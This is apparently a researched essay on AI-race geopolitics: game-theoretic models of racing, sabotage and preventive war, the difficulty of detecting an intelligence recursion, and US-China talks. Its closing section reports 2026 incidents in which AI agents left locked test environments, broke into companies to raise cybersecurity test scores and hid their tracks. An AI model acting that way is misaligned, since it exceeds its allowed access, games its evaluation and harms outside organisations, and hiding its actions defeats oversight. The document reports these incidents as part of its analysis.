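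*The Manhattan Trap* also predicts that even a successful sprint would cause trouble. An advantage over every army probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people who ran it could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would prefer not to race, and that each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

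In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that believes its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when p is greater than 1/9, so even a 12% chance that the rival will hold back is enough.

These numbers strongly favour cooperation. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 8, because the winner dominates the world, and that holding back alone is worth −20, because the loser is dominated. Holding back is then worth 10p − 20(1 − p), and racing is worth 8p + (1 − p). Holding back is better only when p is above 21/23, or about 91%. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint, but they now need inspections good enough to make each almost certain that the other is holding back. As a government's fear of being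 dominated grows, a trust dilemma becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma in practice.

Katzke and Futerman recognise that fear could make a government race despite the danger. In another of their examples, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence first, which the United States considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change its mind only by reducing the chance of China building it first to below 10%.

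*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Many officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. A government would also hesitate to start a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But it might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The risk of attack would therefore be lowest at the start of a crash programme, when outsiders doubt it, and highest near the end.

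A race could also lead to war without a deliberate attack on AI. AI is harder to measure than a stock of planes or missiles, so in a crisis both sides might think they would win. Hackers might also have secretly disabled some of a country's defences, leaving its leaders too confident. A race would add to existing tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes a debate among specialists over whether the race itself is more dangerous than the uncertain period before AGI.

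Withholding chips is less provocative than a sprint, but if it worked well enough it could produce the same kind of lead. Anthropic hopes that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression and give the United States leverage over Beijing. At the recent growth rate of 12- to 15-fold a year, a 24-month lead would give American developers 144 to 225 times the combined inputs of their rivals. China might act cautiously once such a gap existed, but it might also see good reason to keep the gap from opening.

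### Promises not to use a lead

A leader could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use its advantage against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They use the word "trampling" for the outcome that its rivals fear most, in which it uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They consider many assurances, including these:

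| Assurance | How it could reassure a rival | Why the rival may doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Breaking it would damage the leader's reputation | A dominant country may no longer need a good reputation |
| A requirement that Congress be consulted before a first strike | More people could object in time | A fast AI-enabled attack might fall outside the legal definition of a war |
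| AI models that refuse to help attack other countries | The leader couldn't use its models for conquest | Developers can remove the restriction or keep other models secret |
| American chips kept in another country and used remotely | The host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked | The leader might take them back by force |
| Weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The leader couldn't use them to start a war | Engineers would have to make them recognise an attack reliably |

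Two problems affect nearly all of these. A penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. And the people in charge may change, or change their minds once they have the power to dominate others. (The general problem of promises that a stronger country can later break applies well beyond AI.)

Expensive gestures don't solve the problem. Suppose the United States spent $100 billion solely to signal peaceful intentions. A peaceful government might pay this to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive one would gain even more from being left alone until it was strong enough to conquer its rivals. It would pay too, so rivals couldn't tell the two apart. Patell and Guest therefore prefer arrangements that penalize the leader only if it breaks its promise, such as keeping chips abroad, but they admit that governments are very unlikely to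 accept these today.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less extreme situation, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 10%. Assurances that cut the last figure to 20% would halve the overall danger, which might make war look like the worse risk. The assurances would also need to work only until China caught up or found another source of strength.

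Some Americans may see such assurances as a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from avoiding a very destructive war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. This is a good answer if the risk of war is real, but if China would never attack, the United States would be limiting itself without gaining any safety.

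The assurances would have to cover companies as well as the government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a game-playing program built by a Google subsidiary, as a sign of American state power. The US government has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A foreign government that reads this may not be much reassured by a diplomat's promise. Even a sincere promise can cause alarm. If the Pentagon pledged to use AI-designed weapons only in self-defence, its rivals might conclude that it expected to have them soon.

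## When attacking first would pay

Political scientists use the difficulty of trusting a stronger country's promises to explain why countries fight at all.

### Why countries fight when both would prefer a deal

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has an 80% chance of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger country therefore expects 70 from a war (80 − 10) and the weaker one expects 10 (20 − 10). Any deal that gives the stronger country between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than a war would.

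Political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries sometimes fail to reach such deals. His two main answers are private information and commitment problems, as Delaney explains in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*.

Private information means that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and will to fight, and has a reason to exaggerate both. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a military parade twice to make its air force look bigger. If both countries in the example believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 70, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI makes this problem worse because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it.

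A commitment problem arises when a country can't guarantee that it will keep its promises. A rising country may offer generous terms today and mean them, but in a few years it will be strong enough to demand better ones. Its neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. The problem is worst when the rising country may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Delaney thinks is more likely than not if one country alone develops superintelligence. He hopes AI might one day make lie detectors good enough for leaders to prove they intend to honour a treaty, though that wouldn't bind their successors.

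An advantage in striking first can also rule out a deal. Suppose that whichever country attacks first wins 70% of the time, and that war still costs each side 10. Each country expects 60 from a surprise attack, so no split of the 100 at stake can give both as much as they expect from attacking. Fearon used this logic to explain pre-emptive wars, while the commitment problem explains preventive ones.

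### Powell's inequality

Robert Powell, another political scientist, worked out how fast power has to shift before a deal becomes impossible. His condition, from *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), looks like this in simplified notation:

δR₁ − R₀ > B − (A₀ + R₀)

- B is today's value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future.
- A₀ is what the declining state can expect from fighting now.
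- R₀ is what the rising state can expect from fighting now.
- R₁ is what the rising state can expect from fighting next year, when it is stronger.
- δ is what one unit next year is worth today, a little less than 1.

War follows when the rising state, by waiting a year, would improve its position by more than the two states would lose by fighting.

Cancelling R₀ leaves A₀ > B − δR₁, which makes the reason easier to see. Next year the rising state will accept nothing less than R₁, because it could get that much by fighting. Peace can therefore give the declining state at most B − δR₁, even if it takes everything this year. If it can get more than that by fighting now, no offer will persuade it not to attack.

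In an invented example, B is 100, and a war destroys 20 and gives the other 80 to the winner. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so A₀ is 48 and R₀ is 32. With δ at 0.95, whether attacking first pays depends on how strong the rising state will be next year.

| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising state's chance of winning, this year | 40% | 40% |
| Rising state's chance of winning, next year | 50% | 90% |
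| How much it gains by waiting | 6 | 36.4 |
| How much peace saves | 20 | 20 |
| Most the declining state can get from peace | 62 | 31.6 |
| What the declining state gets by fighting now | 48 | 48 |
| Outcome | A deal is possible | War |

The tipping point for an attack is a rise to about 68%. But if the rising state went from 40% to 90% over five years, by 10 points a year, it would never gain more than 6 by waiting another year, so the declining state could make a small concession each year and never have a good reason to fight. The total shift matters less than how much of it happens before the declining state can respond, which is why strongly superexponential growth would be so dangerous if it occurred.

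A war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than 20. If it destroyed 80, the declining state could expect only 12 from fighting and the rising state 8. Even if the rising state's chance of winning increased to 90%, it would gain only about 9 by waiting. Peace would save 80, so neither side would attack.

A decisive strategic advantage changes this, because the stronger state could be sure of winning and lose little. If it were certain to win next year and lost only 5, R₁ would be 95. It would gain 82 by waiting, slightly more than peace saves. The declining state would get at most 9.75 from peace and 12 from war, so it would narrowly prefer war. But this assumes the declining state is certain that its rival will succeed. With these numbers, it would have to be about 97% sure for war to be the better choice, and intelligence about a rival's AI project is unlikely ever to be that good.

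### Sabotage as a third choice

In Powell's theory, states can only fight or make a deal. The extension below adds sabotage to the nuclear example. It is not part of his theory, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose sabotage costs 1 and has a 30% chance of preventing the rival's rise. The rival detects half of all attempts and goes to war over a fifth of those it detects, so one attempt in ten leads to war. Sabotage is better than waiting when

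(1 − r) × s × (G − N) > c + r × (N − A₀)

where s is the chance of success, r the chance of war, c the cost of the operation, N the most the state can get by doing nothing, and G the most it can get once it has stopped the rival for good. The left side is the average gain from stopping the rival. The right side is the cost of the operation plus the average loss from a war.

G is 92.4 in this example. N depends on how likely the state thinks the rival is to gain a decisive advantage next year.

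| Believed chance that the rival succeeds | Do nothing | Go to war | Sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 84 | 12 | 78 |
| 30% | 68 | 12 | 68 |
| 50% | 51 | 12 | 57 |
| 100% | 10 | 12 | 31 |

Sabotage becomes worthwhile when the state puts the rival's chance of winning at about 30%, compared with 97% for war. A moderately worried government would never choose war but might well choose sabotage. This is probably the main reason to expect more sabotage than war in an AI race.

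If the state believes that the rival has a 50% chance, sabotage is no longer worthwhile once more than 22% of attempts lead to war. Nor is it worthwhile if success only delays the rival. The table assumes that a successful attack stops the rival permanently, which is worth 41 to this state. A one-year delay is worth only about 2.4, much less than the expected loss from war, though a state that could use the year to catch up would gain more.

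### How likely preventive attack is in an AI race

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which also include strikes that don't lead to war.

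Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of the Anthropic co-founder's newsletter, quotes the four variables behind this judgement.

A country's incentive to attack first depends partly on the shift in power it expects. It has little reason to attack if AGI spreads slowly through a rival's economy and army, because it has time to catch up. It has much more reason if AI can improve itself and change the military balance within months, and if the first country to develop AGI stays ahead.

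The second variable is how well an attack would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, destroying them might delay it considerably, but an attack achieves less if the work is spread over many sites.

The third is what an attacker would have to spend and risk, including the risk of a general war. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less effective and more expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the opposite, an agreement not to harden them.

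The fourth factor is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Britain doesn't fear that the United States will use AGI to conquer it, so it has no reason to attack American data centres, however fast AGI arrives. A country might attack a more hostile rival even without expecting an invasion, because the rival could use AGI to make intolerable demands.

These variables correspond fairly closely to the terms in the inequalities above, except that the fourth decides whether the inequalities apply at all. All four have to favour attack. Burdette and Demelash say leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them and that force could prevent this without causing the general war they feared. Few leaders are likely to believe all of this, which makes the low overall estimate plausible. In a later article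 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette and three colleagues list preventive war among six ways that AI could lead to war, though RAND reports that they think AI probably won't do so.

The finding about monopolies is more surprising, because most of the debate about sabotage concerns a follower attacking a leader. The nuclear example gives the same result with the roles reversed. Suppose a country already has AGI and a decisive advantage, so it would lose only 5 by attacking its rival and keep 95. If the rival catches up, war becomes as destructive as before, and the rival can insist on at least the 8 that it would expect from one. Peace is then worth at most 92.4 to the monopolist. It does better by attacking if it is more than about 66% sure that the rival will catch up, whereas the follower had to be 97% sure that the leader would succeed. The monopolist needs less certainty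 because it would lose so little in a war.

Attacking first would benefit an AGI monopolist only if AGI let it fight a war with few losses. If AGI brought a large advantage but left the rival's nuclear weapons intact, the monopolist would have as much to lose as anyone. It would also have no reason to attack if its lead were growing on its own.

Leaders' beliefs affect the risk of an attack as much as the technology does. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. The RAND exercises described earlier support this finding. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They could explain to leaders how powerful AI may become, which might make an attack more likely, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that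 powerful AI turns out to be stabilising. He doesn't think the usual answer, that leaders should obviously know the truth, resolves the dilemma.

Avoiding the subject seems a poor choice, though. Leaders will hear about AGI from companies that want their support, and a government that first takes it seriously during a crisis has less time to look for a deal.

### A race that danger doesn't slow

Leaders who believe in AGI may also believe that it could escape human control and harm everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by finance researcher David Tan, argues that this fear won't make them more careful. His model is about whether to deploy AGI first or hold back, and it doesn't include sabotage.

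Two players can each deploy AGI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and whoever deployed it gets a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D, including the one that held back. If the winner takes everything, the average results are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so a player who compares them deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however severe the disaster would be, whereas the damage from retaliation does affect the decision to launch a nuclear first strike.

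For illustration, suppose V is 10, π is 80%, D is 100 and I is 1. Deploying first gives 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and coming second gives −20. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first and lose 13 than come second and lose 20.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, a player deploys to avoid coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deploying makes sense in its own right only when the prize is worth more than 26.25. If the disaster were ten times worse, the upper threshold would rise to about 251 and the lower one would stay at 1.25. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which racing is a mistake, but doesn't stop the race.

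Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Coming second now means losing 30 instead of 20. The player would deploy even if AGI were worthless, since losing 21 is better than losing 30. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with D. He notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way.

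The result depends on what a player expects its rival to do if the player waits. The model assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, and no more safely than the player would. If the player instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will deploy, it expects to lose 10 on average by waiting, compared with 13 by deploying. With these numbers, the player should deploy only if it is at least 65% sure that the rival otherwise would. Tan acknowledges that his model applies to a race already under way, and contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

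Tan considers two ways to change the incentives. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as both players together would want, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, because the disaster hits both players. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help. The second is for the winner to share the prize with the loser, who would have to receive about 49% of it in the example above. A country that expected nearly half the benefits of its rival's AGI would have little reason to race or commit sabotage, but it would need to believe that the winner would share them, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

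Inspections help early in the race, because a country that can see its rival is years from success has time for safety work. Near the end they may do harm, because a country that learns its rival is about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. It would also have its strongest reason for sabotage then.

### When self-interest favours a pause

A second model has a more hopeful result. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two selfish countries may both prefer to pause work on superintelligence. This model too covers racing and holding back but not sabotage.

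In this model, a safe win is worth 1. A country that races has an 85% chance of keeping its superintelligence under control if it wins. One that pauses works more slowly but is certain to keep control if it wins. Four other quantities decide the outcome:

- The capability gap is how far the front-runner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both countries, and it can be larger than the value of winning.
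- Uncertainty, σ, is how much the result depends on luck rather than on capability and speed.

If two equally capable countries are in a winner-takes-all race and σ is 0.1, the formulas give thresholds for C of about 1.6 and 8.9. Each country races whatever the other does if C is below the lower threshold, and pauses whatever the other does if C is above the higher one. Between the thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause too, which resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more.

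| Evenly matched countries | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes everything, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps something, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A large gap between the countries can produce a different outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose the front-runner has a 95% chance of winning if both behave alike, with the other settings as in the first row. The front-runner will pause even if losing control would do very little harm, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has almost no chance unless it cuts corners, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9.

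The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether one country's restraint makes everyone safer or simply leaves the outcome to its rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses alone can still win, and if it does, there is no disaster. For the evenly matched countries in the first row, this happens about 18% of the time, which lowers the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. That reduction is enough for the cost of disaster, C, to affect the country's decision. If a pausing country had no chance of winning, C would drop out of its decision whenever its rival was racing, just as D does in Tan's model.

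Roussel and colleagues' assumptions favor a pause. A country that "pauses" in their model is more like a careful developer than one that has stopped, because it can still build superintelligence and is then certain to control it. No known method offers that certainty. They describe σ as covering doubts about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ only affects who wins. They also chose the 15% risk from a wide range of expert opinion, and they say that adding more countries would probably make a pause harder.

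They argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as costly, which would move the world towards a pause. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. This shows public concern, but not how leaders would weigh that concern against losing to a rival. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

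The models suggest a partial answer to Clark's dilemma. A leader who hears only that AGI brings dominance has a reason to race or attack, but also hearing that AGI might escape control may give them a reason to pause, unless they conclude that only their own country can be trusted to build it.

Adding sabotage would change both models. In the example from Tan's model, a player that expects its rival to deploy loses 13 by deploying first or 20 by waiting. If it could stop the rival instead, neither would deploy and it would lose nothing. Sabotage would be its best choice if it worked more than 35% of the time, leaving aside the cost of the operation and the risk of retaliation. In Roussel and colleagues' lopsided race, the front-runner pauses while the laggard keeps going, so the front-runner might want to sabotage the laggard to make its own pause safer. A government could therefore turn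 to sabotage because it fears AGI itself, even if it doesn't want to win the race.

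## Whether rivals would see a breakthrough coming and read it correctly

In the earlier example with sabotage as a third choice, a government found sabotage worthwhile once it put its rival's chance of success at about 30%, and war only at about 97%. To estimate that chance, a government has to know how far its rival has progressed, and the most useful evidence is inside the rival's laboratories.

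### What an outsider can see

Frontier AI needs large buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that few companies can make, so a foreign intelligence agency can follow part of the work from a distance.

| What an outsider can observe | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | Where the big data centres are and roughly when they will open | What will run inside them |
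| Power use | How many chips could be working | Whether they are training a model or answering customers |
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a developer owns | Smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad |
| Published models | What the developer could do some months ago | What it can do now |

Outsiders can't see a developer's algorithms, the models it keeps for itself, or how much of its research AI systems are doing. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a data centre that looks the same from orbit and draws the same power will be able to produce nine times as much after two years. Chip counts are already a poor guide to capability, since the American lead is much shorter than the gap in computing power alone would suggest.

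Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI systems often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has distinctive facilities and few other uses. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. This might stop a rival from mistaking a chatbot for a weapon, but it would do less to expose recursive self-improvement, which could run on ordinary chips in a company's research department.

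Governments are slow to assess even the models that anyone can download. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI (Remler, 2026), counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. By June 2026 the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. Remler wants these assessments within 72 hours of release. He also wants Washington to judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, because rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. An absolute threshold would also make a clearer red line, since testers could check a model against it without knowing how good other models were, though they would need access to the model they were testing.

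Some of the most important models of 2026 stayed in-house. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September, OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model that was stronger than the flagship it had launched days before. The public learned of both models because the companies chose to announce them, which a secret government project would not do. The inputs to AI have recently doubled about every three months, so a developer that held its best model back for six months could be working with four times the inputs reflected in its public models. A government that knows this may add a margin for hidden progress to all its estimates, even when its rival is hiding nothing.

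In the same Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, because states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. In 2026 the race was fast but not very transparent, and competition gives companies good reasons to remain secretive.

### Recognising an intelligence recursion

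Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as the red line. A laboratory that had begun one might move computing power from its customers to its own research, release fewer models, hire fewer people and tighten its security. But laboratories also do all of these things for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a worry about spies.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has begun a recursion this year. Suppose also that such signs would accompany 80% of recursions but would appear in 20% of years without one. Seeing them would raise the government's estimate to only about 17%. A second, independent set of signs, equally strong, would raise it to about 46%. Even if a recursion were certain to bring a decisive advantage, 17% would be too low to justify sabotage in the earlier example. A 46% chance would be high enough for sabotage but far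 too low for war. These numbers are invented, and real signs are seldom independent, because a single decision to keep a project secret could produce several of them at once.

The companies' own figures might seem to be more direct evidence. Anthropic disclosed on 4 June that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and it warned that AI may be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios. Mythos Preview's 64% success rate against human researchers and the 100-fold growth in the share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding agents suggest the same trend.

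None of these figures measures how much research AI does without people. If writing code took half of a laboratory's research time and AI did 80% of that instantly, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, and people would still do all the rest. OpenAI's share can't have been above 1% before it grew 100-fold, so some of that growth reflects the low starting point. More than 80% of code and a 64% success rate are consistent with recursion being either close or years away.

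Self-reported figures would also be a weak trigger for sabotage, because the company decides what to count and outsiders can't check it. At present, a high figure can impress investors and customers. If rivals treated 90% as a red line, a company would prefer to report 85%, and could probably do so honestly by changing its definition of "written by AI".

Whether a red line at recursion would leave time to respond depends on how fast the recursion moves. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", which suggests it would be nearly over before anyone noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Much of this disagreement is about how much of AI research can't be sped up.

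If getting from the start of a recursion to superintelligence would take ten years of research at the old pace, AI that did all of it 1,000 times as fast would finish in less than four days. If 1% of the work still had to go at the old speed, that part alone would take five weeks, and if 10% did, it would take a year. The slow part includes training runs that last weeks or months and waiting for new chips. People who expect a recursion to take days or weeks think AI could find much better algorithms using the chips it already has and small, quick experiments, while those who expect months or years think each step would need large experiments.

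A government that needed two months to notice a recursion, one month to decide what to do and another to prepare would have eight months left in the slowest of these cases. In the other two, it would be too late. Setting the red line earlier would give it more time, but would also mean threatening projects that might never lead to a recursion.

### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

If each side knew exactly how far the other had got, fewer attacks would be based on mistakes, but both sides could also become less careful. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), examines this with a model of two competitors. Each starts with a randomly drawn capability and gives up some performance for safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning, but unsafe work may cause a disaster that harms both. The model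 covers three cases, in which the competitors know neither side's capability, only their own, or both.

Competitors that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change who wins, while those that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. Which effect is stronger depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

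A standard formula for such contests shows why. It gives a competitor's chance of winning as 1/(1 + e^(−m × gap)), where the gap is that competitor's lead in performance and m is the decisiveness. Suppose one competitor gains 0.1 in performance by skimping on safety.

| Decisiveness (invented) | Chance of winning if the two were level | Chance of winning if it was 1 behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m = 0.5 | 50% → 51% | 38% → 39% |
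| m = 5 | 50% → 62% | 0.7% → 1.1% |
| m = 50 | 50% → 99% | Almost zero either way |

In the first row, skimping gains about one percentage point whatever the rival's position, so there is little temptation to do it. In the last row, learning that the rival is level makes skimping very hard to resist.

Using an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues (2016) suggested that knowing rivals' capabilities often makes a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on two extreme assumptions, that the better performer always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their own model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. They also find that the race gets more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the loser, because laggards cut more corners and each side is tempted to rely on the other's caution.

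The value of the inspections that MAIM's proponents want depends partly on how much a lead matters. If Mazarr is right that AI will advance in many small steps, openness should make both countries more careful. But if a lead of a few months could bring a decisive strategic advantage, two countries that inspected each other and found themselves level might both rush.

This model does not include sabotage or war, but Emery and colleagues also summarise research on states that arm themselves. In a model by Debs and Monteiro (2014), war is possible only if the arming state has private information about its capabilities, a result that favours openness. Bas and Coe (2016) find that a rival's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the mere fact that it is arming. An inspectors' report that a rival was years from success would therefore reduce tension, but a report that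 it was weeks away could provoke an attack.

Better information doesn't always slow a project down. According to Emery and colleagues, the United States pressed on with the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

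### What Beijing wants from AI

A government also has to judge what its rival is trying to build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) describes their goal as using AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) likewise describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game" from American ones. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China compares AI to electricity, but one group of Chinese experts does want AGI and expects it to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, rather than from ever larger language models.

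In his CNAS report, Stokes considers four ways of interpreting what China is doing and concludes that its approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He writes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

This should reassure Washington somewhat, though Remler's account suggests why it may not. China's latest five-year plan lists AI first among its "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. The Communist Party wants AI for surveillance, the army and economic growth, and a Chinese company that wanted to refuse the party would have neither legal nor political support. An American analyst could reasonably treat a private Chinese laboratory's progress as the state's. A country that pushes AI in every field might also reach AGI without having set out to build it.

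The political scientist James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI won't make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because the attacker could never test such a complicated operation for real and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off networks. Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that this may not matter, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain this ability has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Burdette and Demelash give leaders' beliefs so much weight for the same reason.

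Public statements can encourage such beliefs. Trump said on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for all kinds of AI. Chinese officials presumably know this, but his usage makes it harder to tell whether an American boast about superintelligence refers to chatbots or to a bid for dominance.

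### When an accident looks like an attack

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had left a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Axios reports. The companies were Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this; they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

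Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. By September, Google and Meta had also acknowledged intrusions by their agents during safety tests, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. OpenAI later said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

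These victims were all in friendly countries or could ask an American company for an explanation. If hundreds of American agents broke into a Chinese AI platform together and hid their tracks, China's security services would see a coordinated American intrusion into the kind of target a saboteur would choose. On the escalation ladder Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a small disruption is a warning, so China might think the United States was threatening something worse.

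Delays in identifying the attacker add to the danger. According to OpenAI's August report and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In a crisis between the United States and China, a similar delay would leave both governments unsure who was responsible, and an American denial made in good faith would be false. Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way, as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

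Real accidents also give saboteurs an excuse. A state that attacked a rival's data centre could blame an escaped AI agent, and after the summer of 2026 that story would be plausible.

### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have begun to work on this problem. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze.

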